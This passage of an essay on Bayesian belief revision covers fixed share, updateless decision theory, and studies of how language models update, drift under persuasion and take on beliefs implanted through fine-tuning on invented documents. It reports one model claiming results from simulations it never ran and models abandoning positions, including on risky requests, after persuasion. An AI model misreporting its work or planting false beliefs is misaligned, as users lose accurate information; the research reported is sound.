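2. The mixing step gives 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is 0.84.

The second step appears to break the rules of Bayesian learning. The agent has already updated on her evidence, and she then raises her credence from 0.833 to 0.84 without any new evidence.

But an ordinary Bayesian could reach the same figure. Suppose she thinks that, between one toss and the next, there is one chance in ten that somebody will replace the coin with another drawn at random from a large bag, in which nine coins in ten are fair. After the first head, her credence that the coin is fair is 0.833. If nobody replaces it, the coin for the second toss is fair with probability 0.833, and if somebody does, with probability 0.9. Her overall probability is

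0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.84.

The same reasoning applies after each later toss, so the two methods always agree. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) shows in general that fixed share is identical to Bayesian prediction with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state, here the coin in use, can change from one step to the next. If α is 0, the coin never changes and the method reduces to ordinary conditionalisation on a single coin. If α is 1, somebody draws a new coin before every toss, so the agent learns nothing useful about the next toss.

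| Tosses so far | Credence that the next coin is fair, if it never changes | Credence that the next coin is fair, with fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 head | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 3 heads | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 20 heads | Less than 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 20 heads, then 3 tails | 0.01 | 0.97 |

An agent who uses fixed share never becomes nearly certain that the next coin is biased, so she can respond quickly when the pattern of results changes.

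In the larger model, the mixing step doesn't change her credence in any proposition, and her credence that the first coin was fair is still 0.833. The 0.84, which looked like a partial return to the old prior, is her credence in a different proposition, that the second coin will be fair. Reflection holds for this proposition as well. Her credence in it is 0.9 before the first toss, then 0.84 if that toss lands heads or 0.97 if it lands tails, and the expected value of her later credence is 0.9.

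### Whether the larger prior belongs to the agent

The equivalence does not show that everyone who uses fixed share believes in a bag of coins. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, call their algorithms technically Bayesian but do not interpret the prior as an expression of belief. They make no assumptions about how the data arise, and they value the prior for guarantees that hold for any data.

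One such guarantee applies when a forecaster's penalty for each result is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave it. With two equally weighted forecasters to follow, a hundred tosses and the best choice of α, her total penalty will be at most about 7 points higher than that of someone who knew in advance which forecaster to follow and when to switch to the other. She can rely on this even if she is certain that nobody will touch the coin. In her case, the model with the bag is part of the mathematician's proof rather than something she believes.

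For a single change of credence, the larger prior is not unique. The bell that took the agent from 0.9 to 0.5 had a probability of 0.2, and its silence would have made her certain that the coin was fair. We could instead have given it a probability of 0.1, in which case its silence would have taken her to 0.94. Both priors fit her actual credences before and after the change, but they differ on what she would have believed if the bell had not rung. Unless she had some disposition or opinion about that, we cannot say that either prior describes her.

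Diaconis and Zabell consider a more realistic case. A doctor has assigned probabilities to the eight possible results of three operations using a new procedure. A colleague then tells her that another hospital has performed the procedure 100 times, with 80 successes. Her eight possibilities don't include reports from other hospitals, so she cannot condition on the news. She could try to imagine that she had not heard it, construct a prior that covers such reports, and then condition on this one. Diaconis and Zabell call this retrospective conditioning and point out that it is psychologically very difficult.

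Redescribing the change as learning also takes no less work than starting again. To condition on the report E, the doctor needs a probability for "A and E" for each event A she cares about. Once she has set the probability of E, choosing these probabilities amounts to choosing her new credences in A directly. If she first works out what she now thinks about the operations and then picks a larger prior that yields those credences, the prior records her conclusion without supporting it.

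The exercise may still help her. If she asks how often hospitals report such results and how similar their patients are to hers, she may notice considerations she would otherwise have missed. She may also find that she had relevant opinions before the news. Suppose a doctor would have said the day before that 80 successes in 100 elsewhere would make her optimistic. She was already disposed to respond that way, even though she had not written it into her model, so the larger prior reasonably describes what she thought.

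David Lewis would have set a higher standard, since he held that an ideally rational agent always conditionalises and regarded Jeffrey's rule as advice for people who might mistake their evidence. Huttegger replies that the contrast is less sharp than it seems. If someone's possible changes satisfy his version of Reflection, she has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalising on propositions that she may be unable to express. Skyrms made a similar suggestion about a machine whose credences might change by no recognisable rule at the level its engineer understands, even though it conditionalises at the level of machine code. Someone could check this by inspecting the code, but there is no similar way to check a counterpart whose existence follows only from a theorem.

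If an agent does have opinions about the matter, her bets can help show whether the larger prior is hers. The agent described earlier has a credence of 0.9 that the coin is fair and foresees a credence of 0.5 whatever happens. She might expect somebody to replace the coin with one from a bag in which half the coins are fair. She will then pay 50p for a £1 bet that the new coin is fair, but she will still pay 90p for the same bet on the old one. If she is instead going to re-select her prior, there is only one coin, and the price she will pay for a bet on it falls from 90p to 50p.

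## Acting on the prior without updating it

The agents described so far use a prior to work out what to believe now, and then act on those beliefs. An agent who follows updateless decision theory instead uses an early prior to choose a plan that covers everything she might observe, and then does what the plan prescribes for what she actually observes. Even when she knows that a coin has landed tails, she gives heads the same weight in deciding what to do as she did before the toss.

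The theory comes from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) as a way for an AI program to choose its outputs, but people can apply the same reasoning to their own choices.

### Choosing a whole policy

A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Its expected value is

U(policy) = sum, over the possible outcomes, of P(outcome, if she follows the policy) × utility of the outcome,

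where P is her early prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the procedure. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates this value for every policy and finds the best one. When an observation arrives, she looks up the action that the best policy assigns to it, and needs no further calculation.

Dai's first version used the prior to choose each action separately, so an agent could fail to coordinate her choices across different observations. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her $10 or $20, but she gets nothing if she would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent who considers each side separately may take the $10 because she expects that she would have taken it in the other case. An agent who compares policies covering both results always takes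 the $20.

In most situations, the best policy is to act as an agent who conditionalises would. Suppose the agent with a prior of 0.9 that a coin is fair can pay 40p, after three heads, for a bet that returns £1 if the coin is fair. By her prior, a policy of buying the bet is worth 0.1125 × £1 − 0.1854 × 40p, or 3.8p. If she conditionalises first, the bet is worth 20.7p. The second figure is the first divided by 0.1854, her prior probability of three heads, so the two always have the same sign and both methods lead to the same decision about whether to buy.

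The updateless agent still responds to evidence, because her policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. Her choices differ from a conditionalising agent's only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens if she observes something else.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a case is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest imaginary being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega now tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

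| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Expected value by the prior | Expected value given tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent who conditionalises on how the coin landed before choosing refuses to pay, because paying can now only cost her $100, while the updateless agent pays. The two can agree on every fact, including how the coin landed, but only the first uses that knowledge to weigh the two policies.

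Before the toss, the agent who conditionalises would also have wanted to commit to paying. LessWrong describes the conflict between this wish and her later refusal as dynamic inconsistency. The economists' axiom of dynamic consistency does not cover this case, because paying and refusing lead to different results after heads as well as after tails.

People disagree about whether the conflict shows that she should pay. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, criticises a related theory for judging a choice by how well people who make it tend to do. In one of his examples, people who choose irrationally usually leave with a million dollars, while people who choose rationally leave with $1,000, because the situation favours irrational people. By the same reasoning, it may be good to be someone who pays Omega even though paying is a mistake once the coin has landed tails. A defender of updateless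 decision theory would answer that a theory should recommend the choices an agent would want to have committed herself to.

### Paying for possibilities known to be false

The choice of prior matters more for an updateless agent because evidence never changes the weights she uses to compare policies. Agents who conditionalise usually make similar choices once they share enough evidence, but two updateless agents may come to agree about every fact and still follow different policies.

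A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an example in which an agent must decide what to do from her prior alone. A box contains either Omega or another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The agent must choose her policy before she opens the box.

| Prior probability of No-mega | Value of paying Omega | Value of refusing Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,950 | 0 |
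| 0.1 | $4,455 | $1,000 |
| 0.3 | $3,465 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | $2,475 | $5,000 |

If Omega comes out of the box and asks for $100, the agent learns that No-mega was never there. She should still refuse if her prior for No-mega was above about a third, even though she knows she will not get the reward that justifies refusing.

Abram Demski argues that this makes it hard for an updateless agent to learn. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), he imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to conditionalise before acting. If an agent's prior gives this world a probability of one in a thousand, a reward of about $5 million is enough to make her refuse to pay Omega on Earth, even if she is certain that she lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior gives some weight to many worlds as strange as Lizard World.

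Commenters on the essay raise two doubts. The first is that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. For example, someone might avoid apples all her life because she thinks a god may reward her for it after death. Demski agrees, but thinks the updateless agent is worse off. This seems right, because an agent who conditionalises can at least dismiss worlds that she knows are not her own. The second doubt is that for every world that rewards a policy, there may be another that punishes it, so their effects cancel out. Demski accepts that he overstated his case but doubts that everything would cancel.

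He also describes a mugging that never ends. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss, and would have paid $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. Each payment is worth as much as the first according to the prior, so the updateless agent keeps paying. After a hundred weeks she has spent $10,000. Demski expects many readers to feel that she has become a fool, but some commenters would happily keep paying. One saw no difference between this and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. The objection is a good one, and Demski admits that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

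Demski considers a possible remedy in which the agent updates after a delay. At time t, she would choose the policy that looked best by her credences at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. If the delay were a year, she would pay Omega for a year and then stop. This agent never re-selects her prior, because she eventually conditionalises on all her evidence. By her original prior, however, each later refusal loses her an expected $4,950, so at the start she would want to prevent herself from stopping. Demski replies that this reason is only as good as the prior it depends on, though he does not claim that rationality requires the delayed rule.

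### Which prior should count

The most obvious prior to act on is the one the agent held when she adopted the theory. What the theory recommends then depends on when she adopted it. If she did so only after hearing that the coin landed tails, she gives heads no weight and refuses to pay. Discussions of counterfactual mugging usually avoid this result by giving heads a probability of one half, even though the story begins with the news of tails. Demski points out that someone has to construct this prior from the story, and that the theory does not explain how. An early prior also leaves out everything the agent had not yet thought of.

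She might instead use an idealised prior. In comments on a later proposal, *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader recalls that Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* tells an agent to estimate her initial credences and follow the plan they favour. One of the proposal's authors suggests interpreting these as the credences she would or should have had, had she been aware of more. The prior then no longer depends on accidents of her history, but she has to judge what she should have believed, and her judgement may change.

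A third possibility is to choose the prior now. If she lets the news of tails influence her choice, she may pick a prior that makes tails nearly certain, and under the theory she will then act as she would if she had conditionalised. She loses the benefit of commitment because Omega predicts what she will do. If tails would lead her to re-select her prior and refuse, she gets nothing after heads either, and the value of her plan falls from $4,950 to $0.

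Omega is harder to escape than the bookmaker in Lewis's argument because Omega foresees even the changes of prior that the agent neither plans nor foresees.

But re-selecting her prior undermines her commitment only if it changes what she would do after tails, and many changes would not. Paying is the better policy whenever the prior gives heads a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. Suppose she comes to think, for reasons unrelated to this toss, that she should have started with a probability of 0.1 for heads. By her new prior, the policy of paying still has an expected value of $910, so she would still pay after tails, and Omega would reward her after heads.

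### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed a version of the theory for agents who discover hypotheses they had not thought of. They were concerned about advanced AI systems that bargain with one another. The first to commit to a tough position may gain an advantage, so each has a reason to commit early, before it has thought of everything that matters.

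Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare. The predictor knows her policy in advance and chooses its best response. It will dare if her policy is to swerve when it dares, but it will swerve if her policy is to dare whatever happens, so always daring is the better policy for her to adopt.

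Alice commits to daring without having considered that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever her policy is. She thinks of this type only after she sees the predictor dare. A closed-minded agent would keep to her policy and crash. Macé and colleagues also point out that a closed-minded policy can fail to give any guidance, for instance if the agent discovers a rule that forbids the action the policy prescribes.

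An open-minded agent does two things when her awareness grows:

- She replaces her prior with the one that she now thinks she should have had at the start, given all the hypotheses she is now aware of.
- She switches to the policy that this prior rates best, among those that fit what she has already done.

She does not condition the new prior on what she has seen. Under the new prior, always daring has an expected value of −10 times the probability of the crazy type, while swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1 against either type. So she should swerve if she thinks she should have given the crazy type a probability above 0.1. The table shows what different agents do after seeing the predictor dare.

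| Agent | If the new prior gives "crazy" 0.05 | If the new prior gives "crazy" 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded | Dares | Swerves |
| Conditionalises before acting | Swerves | Swerves |

Others can sometimes exploit an agent that follows this proposal. A normal predictor will dare if it foresees that Alice, on seeing it dare, will think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1 from a predictor that would otherwise have swerved. Macé and colleagues therefore consider a version that revises the policy only when the revision does not allow this kind of exploitation. In the example, Alice would have to keep daring. With a new prior of 0.5 for the crazy type, that policy has an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving. They still prefer the first version.

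One reader objected in the comments that any way of revoking a commitment makes it less valuable. The reader suggested that Alice instead include a catch-all hypothesis from the start and choose the best policy given that. The reply was that this might make her more cautious about committing, but she would still have to decide what to do once she had thought of the crazy type.

The commenter who wrote the original post on commitment races raised a more serious objection, that agents could compete to influence one another's priors. A player might adopt an extreme strategy so that its opponents would think of it, revise their priors and give in. The proposal's defenders replied that other players could gain only by making an agent aware of possibilities she would have wanted to know about from the start.

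That reply depends on how she sets her new prior. If she divides her probability equally among the types she has thought of, a normal predictor can get her to swerve by daring. If she instead estimates how common crazy predictors are and arrives at 0.05, she will keep daring, and the predictor gains nothing by daring. As with any new hypothesis, she has to make this estimate without counting what she has already seen, which here is the predictor's move. Macé and colleagues do not specify a rule for setting priors.

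They also consider when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. She might do so to save computation, to protect herself from beliefs she would not now endorse, or because other players can simulate a fixed policy more easily and so take it more seriously.

### Revising the prior without a new hypothesis

Demski wants to let an agent revise her prior even when she has thought of nothing new. He imagines people building an updateless AI who want it to use their own prior, but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. If the AI acts forever on an equal mixture of the two, the result may be disastrous by the standards of the correct one, so they would want it to find out which candidate is correct and act on that. Demski argues that people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

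This resembles Levi's demand for good reasons, but Demski needs a way to distinguish learning which prior is correct from learning how the coin landed. A critic of the essay argued that no general rule can draw this distinction, since a being like Omega could punish an agent for either. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, also doubts that a fully satisfactory version of the theory exists. Demski answers that an agent who faces the same offer many times can sometimes accept it and sometimes refuse it.

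He illustrates this with a bargain between the two ways the coin could have landed. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 up to five times, based on a single toss. She chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of what she would have after heads and what she would have after tails.

| Payments | Money after tails | Money after heads | Product, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
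| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0 | $50,500 | 0 |

She pays twice, whereas an agent who maximised expected money by the even prior would pay all five times. Paying exactly twice can maximise expected money only if the prior probability of heads is about 1 per cent, and then every number of payments is equally good. In effect, the bargain has replaced the even prior with one chosen to protect the agent's interests after tails rather than to describe the coin accurately.

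In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski calls a prior that comes from bargaining "fair", in contrast to the agent's "honest" prior, and gives a more general rule. The agent first works out how well she would do under each hypothesis if she conditionalised before acting. She then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that baseline. However, a single hypothesis can block every agreement if any gain under it is a loss under another, and a broad prior will contain many such pairs.

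The general rule also gives up the advice to pay Omega, which first made updateless decision theory attractive. If the agent treats heads and tails as the two parties, her baseline is to refuse Omega, and any payment leaves her worse off after tails, so the parties cannot agree on one. She would pay if Omega also made the offer with heads and tails reversed when the coin landed heads, because she would then gain $9,900 either way.

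## Language models that are trained, deployed and retrained

An updateless agent acts on the same prior however much she learns. A language model in use is fixed in a related way, because reading does not change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its answers still depend on what it reads, and its developer can change the weights by retraining it. In Bayesian terms, reading looks like updating and retraining looks like a change of prior, although the model does not choose the change.

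### Weights and context

A language model takes a text and calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. This text, its context, can include instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text, so the model's weights determine a single probability function over all texts. The model's predictions in any context are that function's conditional probabilities.

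In this narrow sense, a model with fixed weights conditionalises perfectly on an ur-prior. Each new conversation starts from the same function, and the context is the total evidence. What the model read in an earlier conversation has no effect unless something copies it into the new context, much as time-slice rationality requires.

A language model assigns probabilities to texts, whereas a credence is about the world. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several small models 50 versions of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave "heads" more than half the probability. One could call this a prior that coins favour heads, but it may show only that "heads" is the more common word in such sentences.

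Researchers can also ask a model for its credence or infer it from the model's choices, and the two results may differ. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats the link between a model's reported beliefs and its actions as a separate question from the coherence of those beliefs. An agent can truthfully report beliefs that violate the laws of probability.

There is still reason to expect predicting text to involve something like inference. Suppose that nine in ten of the toss records in the training text came from fair coins and the rest from coins that land heads nine times in ten. Predicting a new record well requires, in effect, inferring which kind of coin produced it. After three heads, the best probability for a fourth is 0.66, the same as for the agent with the prior of 0.9. *Everything Is Prediction* generalizes this argument by treating the training text as a mixture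 produced by many hidden "concepts", with the context indicating which one is at work. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a Bayesian predictor is by definition the one that adapts fastest, on average, to tasks from the training mixture, so training for good prediction pushes a model towards being one.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that these results hold for ideal predictors under specified assumptions, and do not show that every prompt triggers Bayesian inference. They also do not show that training is itself conditionalisation over the weights. A trainer that conditionalised would need a probability for every possible setting of the weights and would revise all those probabilities after each text, whereas ordinary training keeps one setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce errors.

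The context also contains much that is not evidence. For example, a request to argue for one side of a question changes what the model writes but doesn't make that side more likely to be right.

### The martingale test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) introduced an influential test of how models update on examples in the context. In the paper's example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and asks a model to generate the rest. The generated results add no information about the drug, so the model's prediction for the hundredth patient, averaged over many runs, should equal its prediction for the fifty-first. This is a version of the martingale property, which the agent with the coin satisfies.

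In one experiment, Falck and colleagues gave models 50 simulated yes-or-no results, had them generate more, and compared the output with what a Bayesian model would produce. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 further results, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 results. In a version with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The researchers call the effect "introspective hallucination" because a model's predictions change in response to its own output. They conclude that this kind of learning is not Bayesian.

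That conclusion assumes that the order of the results does not matter. Because the weights fix a single function over texts, a model's present probability for the hundredth result always equals the average of what it would be after the results in between. The test also requires the hundredth result to be as probable as the fifty-first, which follows only under that assumption. The agent who uses fixed share would fail the test, even though she conditionalises a fixed prior. She thinks that somebody may replace the coin between tosses, so after three heads she gives heads a probability of 0.63 on the next toss but close to 0.54 on a toss far in the future. A model that fails the test therefore has the wrong prior for a drug trial, where the order of patients is irrelevant by design, but it may still be following Bayes' rule.

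The coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this reading. The researchers showed models 100 tosses, with heads coming up 75 per cent of the time in the first half and 25 per cent in the second. A rule that gradually discounts older tosses fitted the models' predictions much better than ordinary updating on all the tosses, and in some cases almost perfectly. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a toss from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. An agent who suspected that the coin might change would also give old tosses less weight.

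Other results are harder to defend as sensible updating. Gupta and colleagues tested models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Telling these models how often the coin landed heads had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Three example tosses were enough to improve their predictions considerably, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the true probability.

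*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same common-sense question repeatedly, with its earlier answers left in the context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The paper suggests that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it cannot reach immediately. This is doubtful, because on one set of questions those probabilities gave the right answer only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered once. The model may have been continuing the pattern of its early answers. When the researchers began the list with five answers the model had given in separate conversations, most of the shift disappeared and accuracy returned to 78 per cent.

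### Conditionalising as a calculation

Larger models do not always update more accurately. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 100 coin tosses, one at a time, and recorded each model's probability of heads after every toss. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent. The larger ones distinguished better between coins but often moved too far towards 0 or 100 per cent. For a coin that has landed heads 75 times in 100, a Bayesian who began with a uniform prior over its bias would give heads on the next toss a probability of 76/102, or about 75 per cent.

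The models in that study gave their probabilities immediately, whereas newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented proteins and told each model the eight classes a protein might belong to, the experiments it could request, and all the relevant probabilities, including the prior. Without intermediate reasoning, models ended up at least 30 per cent less successful than an ideal Bayesian investigator. With intermediate reasoning, the best models came very close to the exact answers, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal investigator throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a proper simulation and again matched the ideal.

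Because the prompt supplied the prior, these results show only that a model can carry out conditionalisation as a calculation, not that the probabilities implicit in its weights change in the same way. Given a record of three heads, a competent model would give 0.61 if asked to start from a prior of 0.9 and 0.15 if asked to start from an even prior, without any change in its own probabilities.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books in models' forecasts of real events. They asked for the probabilities of several related events and checked, for instance, whether exclusive possibilities added up to 1. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the forecasts allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the questions in one conversation, the failure rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma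 4 31B failed in one case out of 30. The models could evidently apply the rules of probability when their earlier answers were in the same conversation, but they did not carry a stable set of credences from one conversation to the next.

### Beliefs that change during a conversation

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question before and after a task. In some trials, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them over ten rounds, and the questions concerned moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. In other trials, the models read long texts or did research on the web, and the questions were political. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

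| Model | After debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

The models' behaviour changed too. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side, and GPT-5 changed sides in 40.6 per cent of cases after debate. Stated positions changed early in the conversation, while behaviour kept changing throughout.

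A good argument can justify a change of mind, so these figures do not show that the models were irrational. It is more troubling that the direction of the changes is predictable. Anyone who has seen the table can predict that GPT-5 will probably abandon its position, whatever that is, if someone argues against it for ten rounds. An agent who could predict this about herself would have reason to revise her opinion immediately or to discount the persuasion later.

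*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this idea into a measurement. Researchers record a model's belief before and after it reasons about a question or receives evidence, and test whether the starting belief predicts the change. It should not if the agent conditionalises. The score is positive if beliefs that start high tend to rise and those that start low tend to fall, and this indicates that the model is entrenching its starting beliefs. Researchers can calculate the score without knowing the right answers, so they can use it on moral and political questions.

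Comparing two models, or two runs of one model, on the same evidence can give a stronger sign of drift. In one test, Samanta and colleagues had models judge who was at fault in a personal conflict. The models favoured the person telling the story more when talking with that person than when only reading the same account. The extra sympathy came from being in the conversation, and being in it is no evidence about who was at fault.

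Consistent answers can conceal this sort of drift. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which a model must secretly choose an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model's internal probabilities may move from one object to another during the game without the other player noticing, because its answers can all still fit a single object.

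### Preference training and calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she considers 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. A language model's initial training encourages calibration because it rewards the model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token, which is a strictly proper measure of accuracy. Developers then usually add preference training, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer, so the reward no longer measures accuracy.

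Suppose 61 per cent of raters prefer the answer "fair" and 39 per cent prefer "biased", and the reward for each answer is the share of raters who prefer it. A model would earn the most by always answering "fair". Developers commonly limit this effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best result under such a penalty is

new probability, proportional to old probability × exp(reward / β),

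where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model began with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39 and β is 0.1, its probability of answering "fair" rises to 0.93. The formula looks like Bayes' rule with the reward in place of the probability of the evidence. But the raters have told the model nothing new about the coin.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions after its initial training but noticeably less well calibrated after the later stages. Falck and colleagues found that in their yes-or-no experiments the largest GPT-3 model passed the martingale test more often than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. They suggest that training the later models to follow instructions may explain this. Such training also has benefits, as the instruction-trained models that Gupta and colleagues tested responded more strongly to statements about how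 a coin was biased.

Further training can repair some of the damage. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a narrower task) so that its first answer to a question would match the answers it settled on later. With one earlier answer in the context, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of questions was 12 percentage points for the fine-tuned model, compared with 25 for the original model answering in the ordinary way. On another set, the gap was 19 points for the fine-tuned model and 13 for the original. Evidently, making a model's credences more stable does not ensure that they are better calibrated.

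### Training a model to update like a Bayesian

A developer can also train a model directly on belief updating. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. From these choices, it has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, number of stops and departure time.

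Qiu and colleagues trained one version of the model Gemma 2 9B to copy the recommendations of a program that starts from a prior over users' preferences and conditionalises, and another to name the flight the user actually wanted. The program is sometimes wrong, but it may still be the better teacher, because it always recommends what the evidence supports, while in the early rounds nobody could work out the user's choice from the evidence available.

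On new users, the first version agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, while the original model did little better than chance. This measure favours the first version, which learned to copy the program, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also looked at the mistakes each version made. When the first version disagreed with the program, it gave on average 52 per cent of its probability to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to the program's last choice. The second version gave them 48 and 26 per cent when it disagreed, so its mistakes were less like a Bayesian's.

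They also estimated each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The first version's beliefs were closer to the program's. Transferring these beliefs into the second version improved its recommendations, but not to the level of the first version's. The two versions therefore differed both in their credences and in how they used those credences, although they started from the same weights and trained on the same task.

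This training gave the first version the program's prior as well as its way of updating. The people who wrote the program chose that prior, not Gemma or its users.

### Implanted beliefs

Some developers deliberately change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news stories and textbook passages, that all treat some claim as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method with one that keeps the claim in the prompt. Researchers trained 25 models with the first method, each on 10,000 documents about a single claim. For the second, they used a few hundred documents for each of a range of claims to train a model to treat whatever appeared in a marked part of the prompt as fact. This worked better than telling an ordinary model that the claim was true. But when a user argued against the claim over several turns,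 the model gave up the belief more easily than models trained directly on the claim did.

This fits the idea that the weights act as a prior and the context as evidence, since further evidence can more easily outweigh what a model has only just read. However, the models that resisted better had also trained on far more documents per claim, so part of the difference may come from the amount of training rather than from where the claim was stored.

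*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that implanting a belief can be very different from learning. Before training a Llama model on a set of documents, researchers asked it how likely they were to be artificial. It rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, yet it came to accept their claims when trained on them. If an agent who conditionalised were sure that somebody had invented the documents to order, she would expect to see them whether the claim was true or false. She would therefore multiply the odds of the claim by 1, and a credence of 0.01 would stay at 0.01. Training, by contrast, makes similar text more probable whatever the source of the documents.

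After training, the models rated documents about their own implanted claims as more realistic than the original model had. If a developer asked such a model whether its change of mind was justified, its answer would therefore rely on standards that the training had already altered. Lewis's fortune-teller had the same problem with her crystal ball. Hanson's pre-rationality condition gives a better check because it considers how the belief arose, and the documents would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

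### Learning from earlier learners

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. In the 2000s, the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish studied a simple version of this in which each learner in a chain gets its data from the one before. They proved that if every learner has the same prior, conditionalises on its data and picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, then the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer.

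Suppose the real coin in the coin example is biased. The first learner sees three tosses of it, updates, and picks "fair" or "biased" with the resulting probabilities. It then generates three tosses from a coin of the kind it picked, and the second learner sees only those. The table gives the probability that each learner picks "fair".

| Learner | Shared prior of 0.9 | Shared even prior |
|---|---|---|
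| 1 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

By the tenth learner, the evidence from the real coin has almost no influence. This is because once "fair" and "biased" occur with their prior probabilities, the tosses they generate occur exactly as often as the prior predicts. Averaging a learner's posterior over such tosses gives back the prior.

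Each learner keeps its prior and updates correctly on the tosses it sees, but only the first learner sees tosses of the real coin. Each later learner sees tosses generated by its predecessor. If each learner had an even chance of seeing three real tosses instead, the chain with the prior of 0.9 would settle at 0.79 and so retain some of the evidence.

The result also depends on how learners choose a hypothesis. If they always chose the more probable one, every learner with the prior of 0.9 would wrongly choose "fair", because it remains more probable even after three heads. With the even prior, this rule would make the chain settle at 0.68 instead of 0.50.

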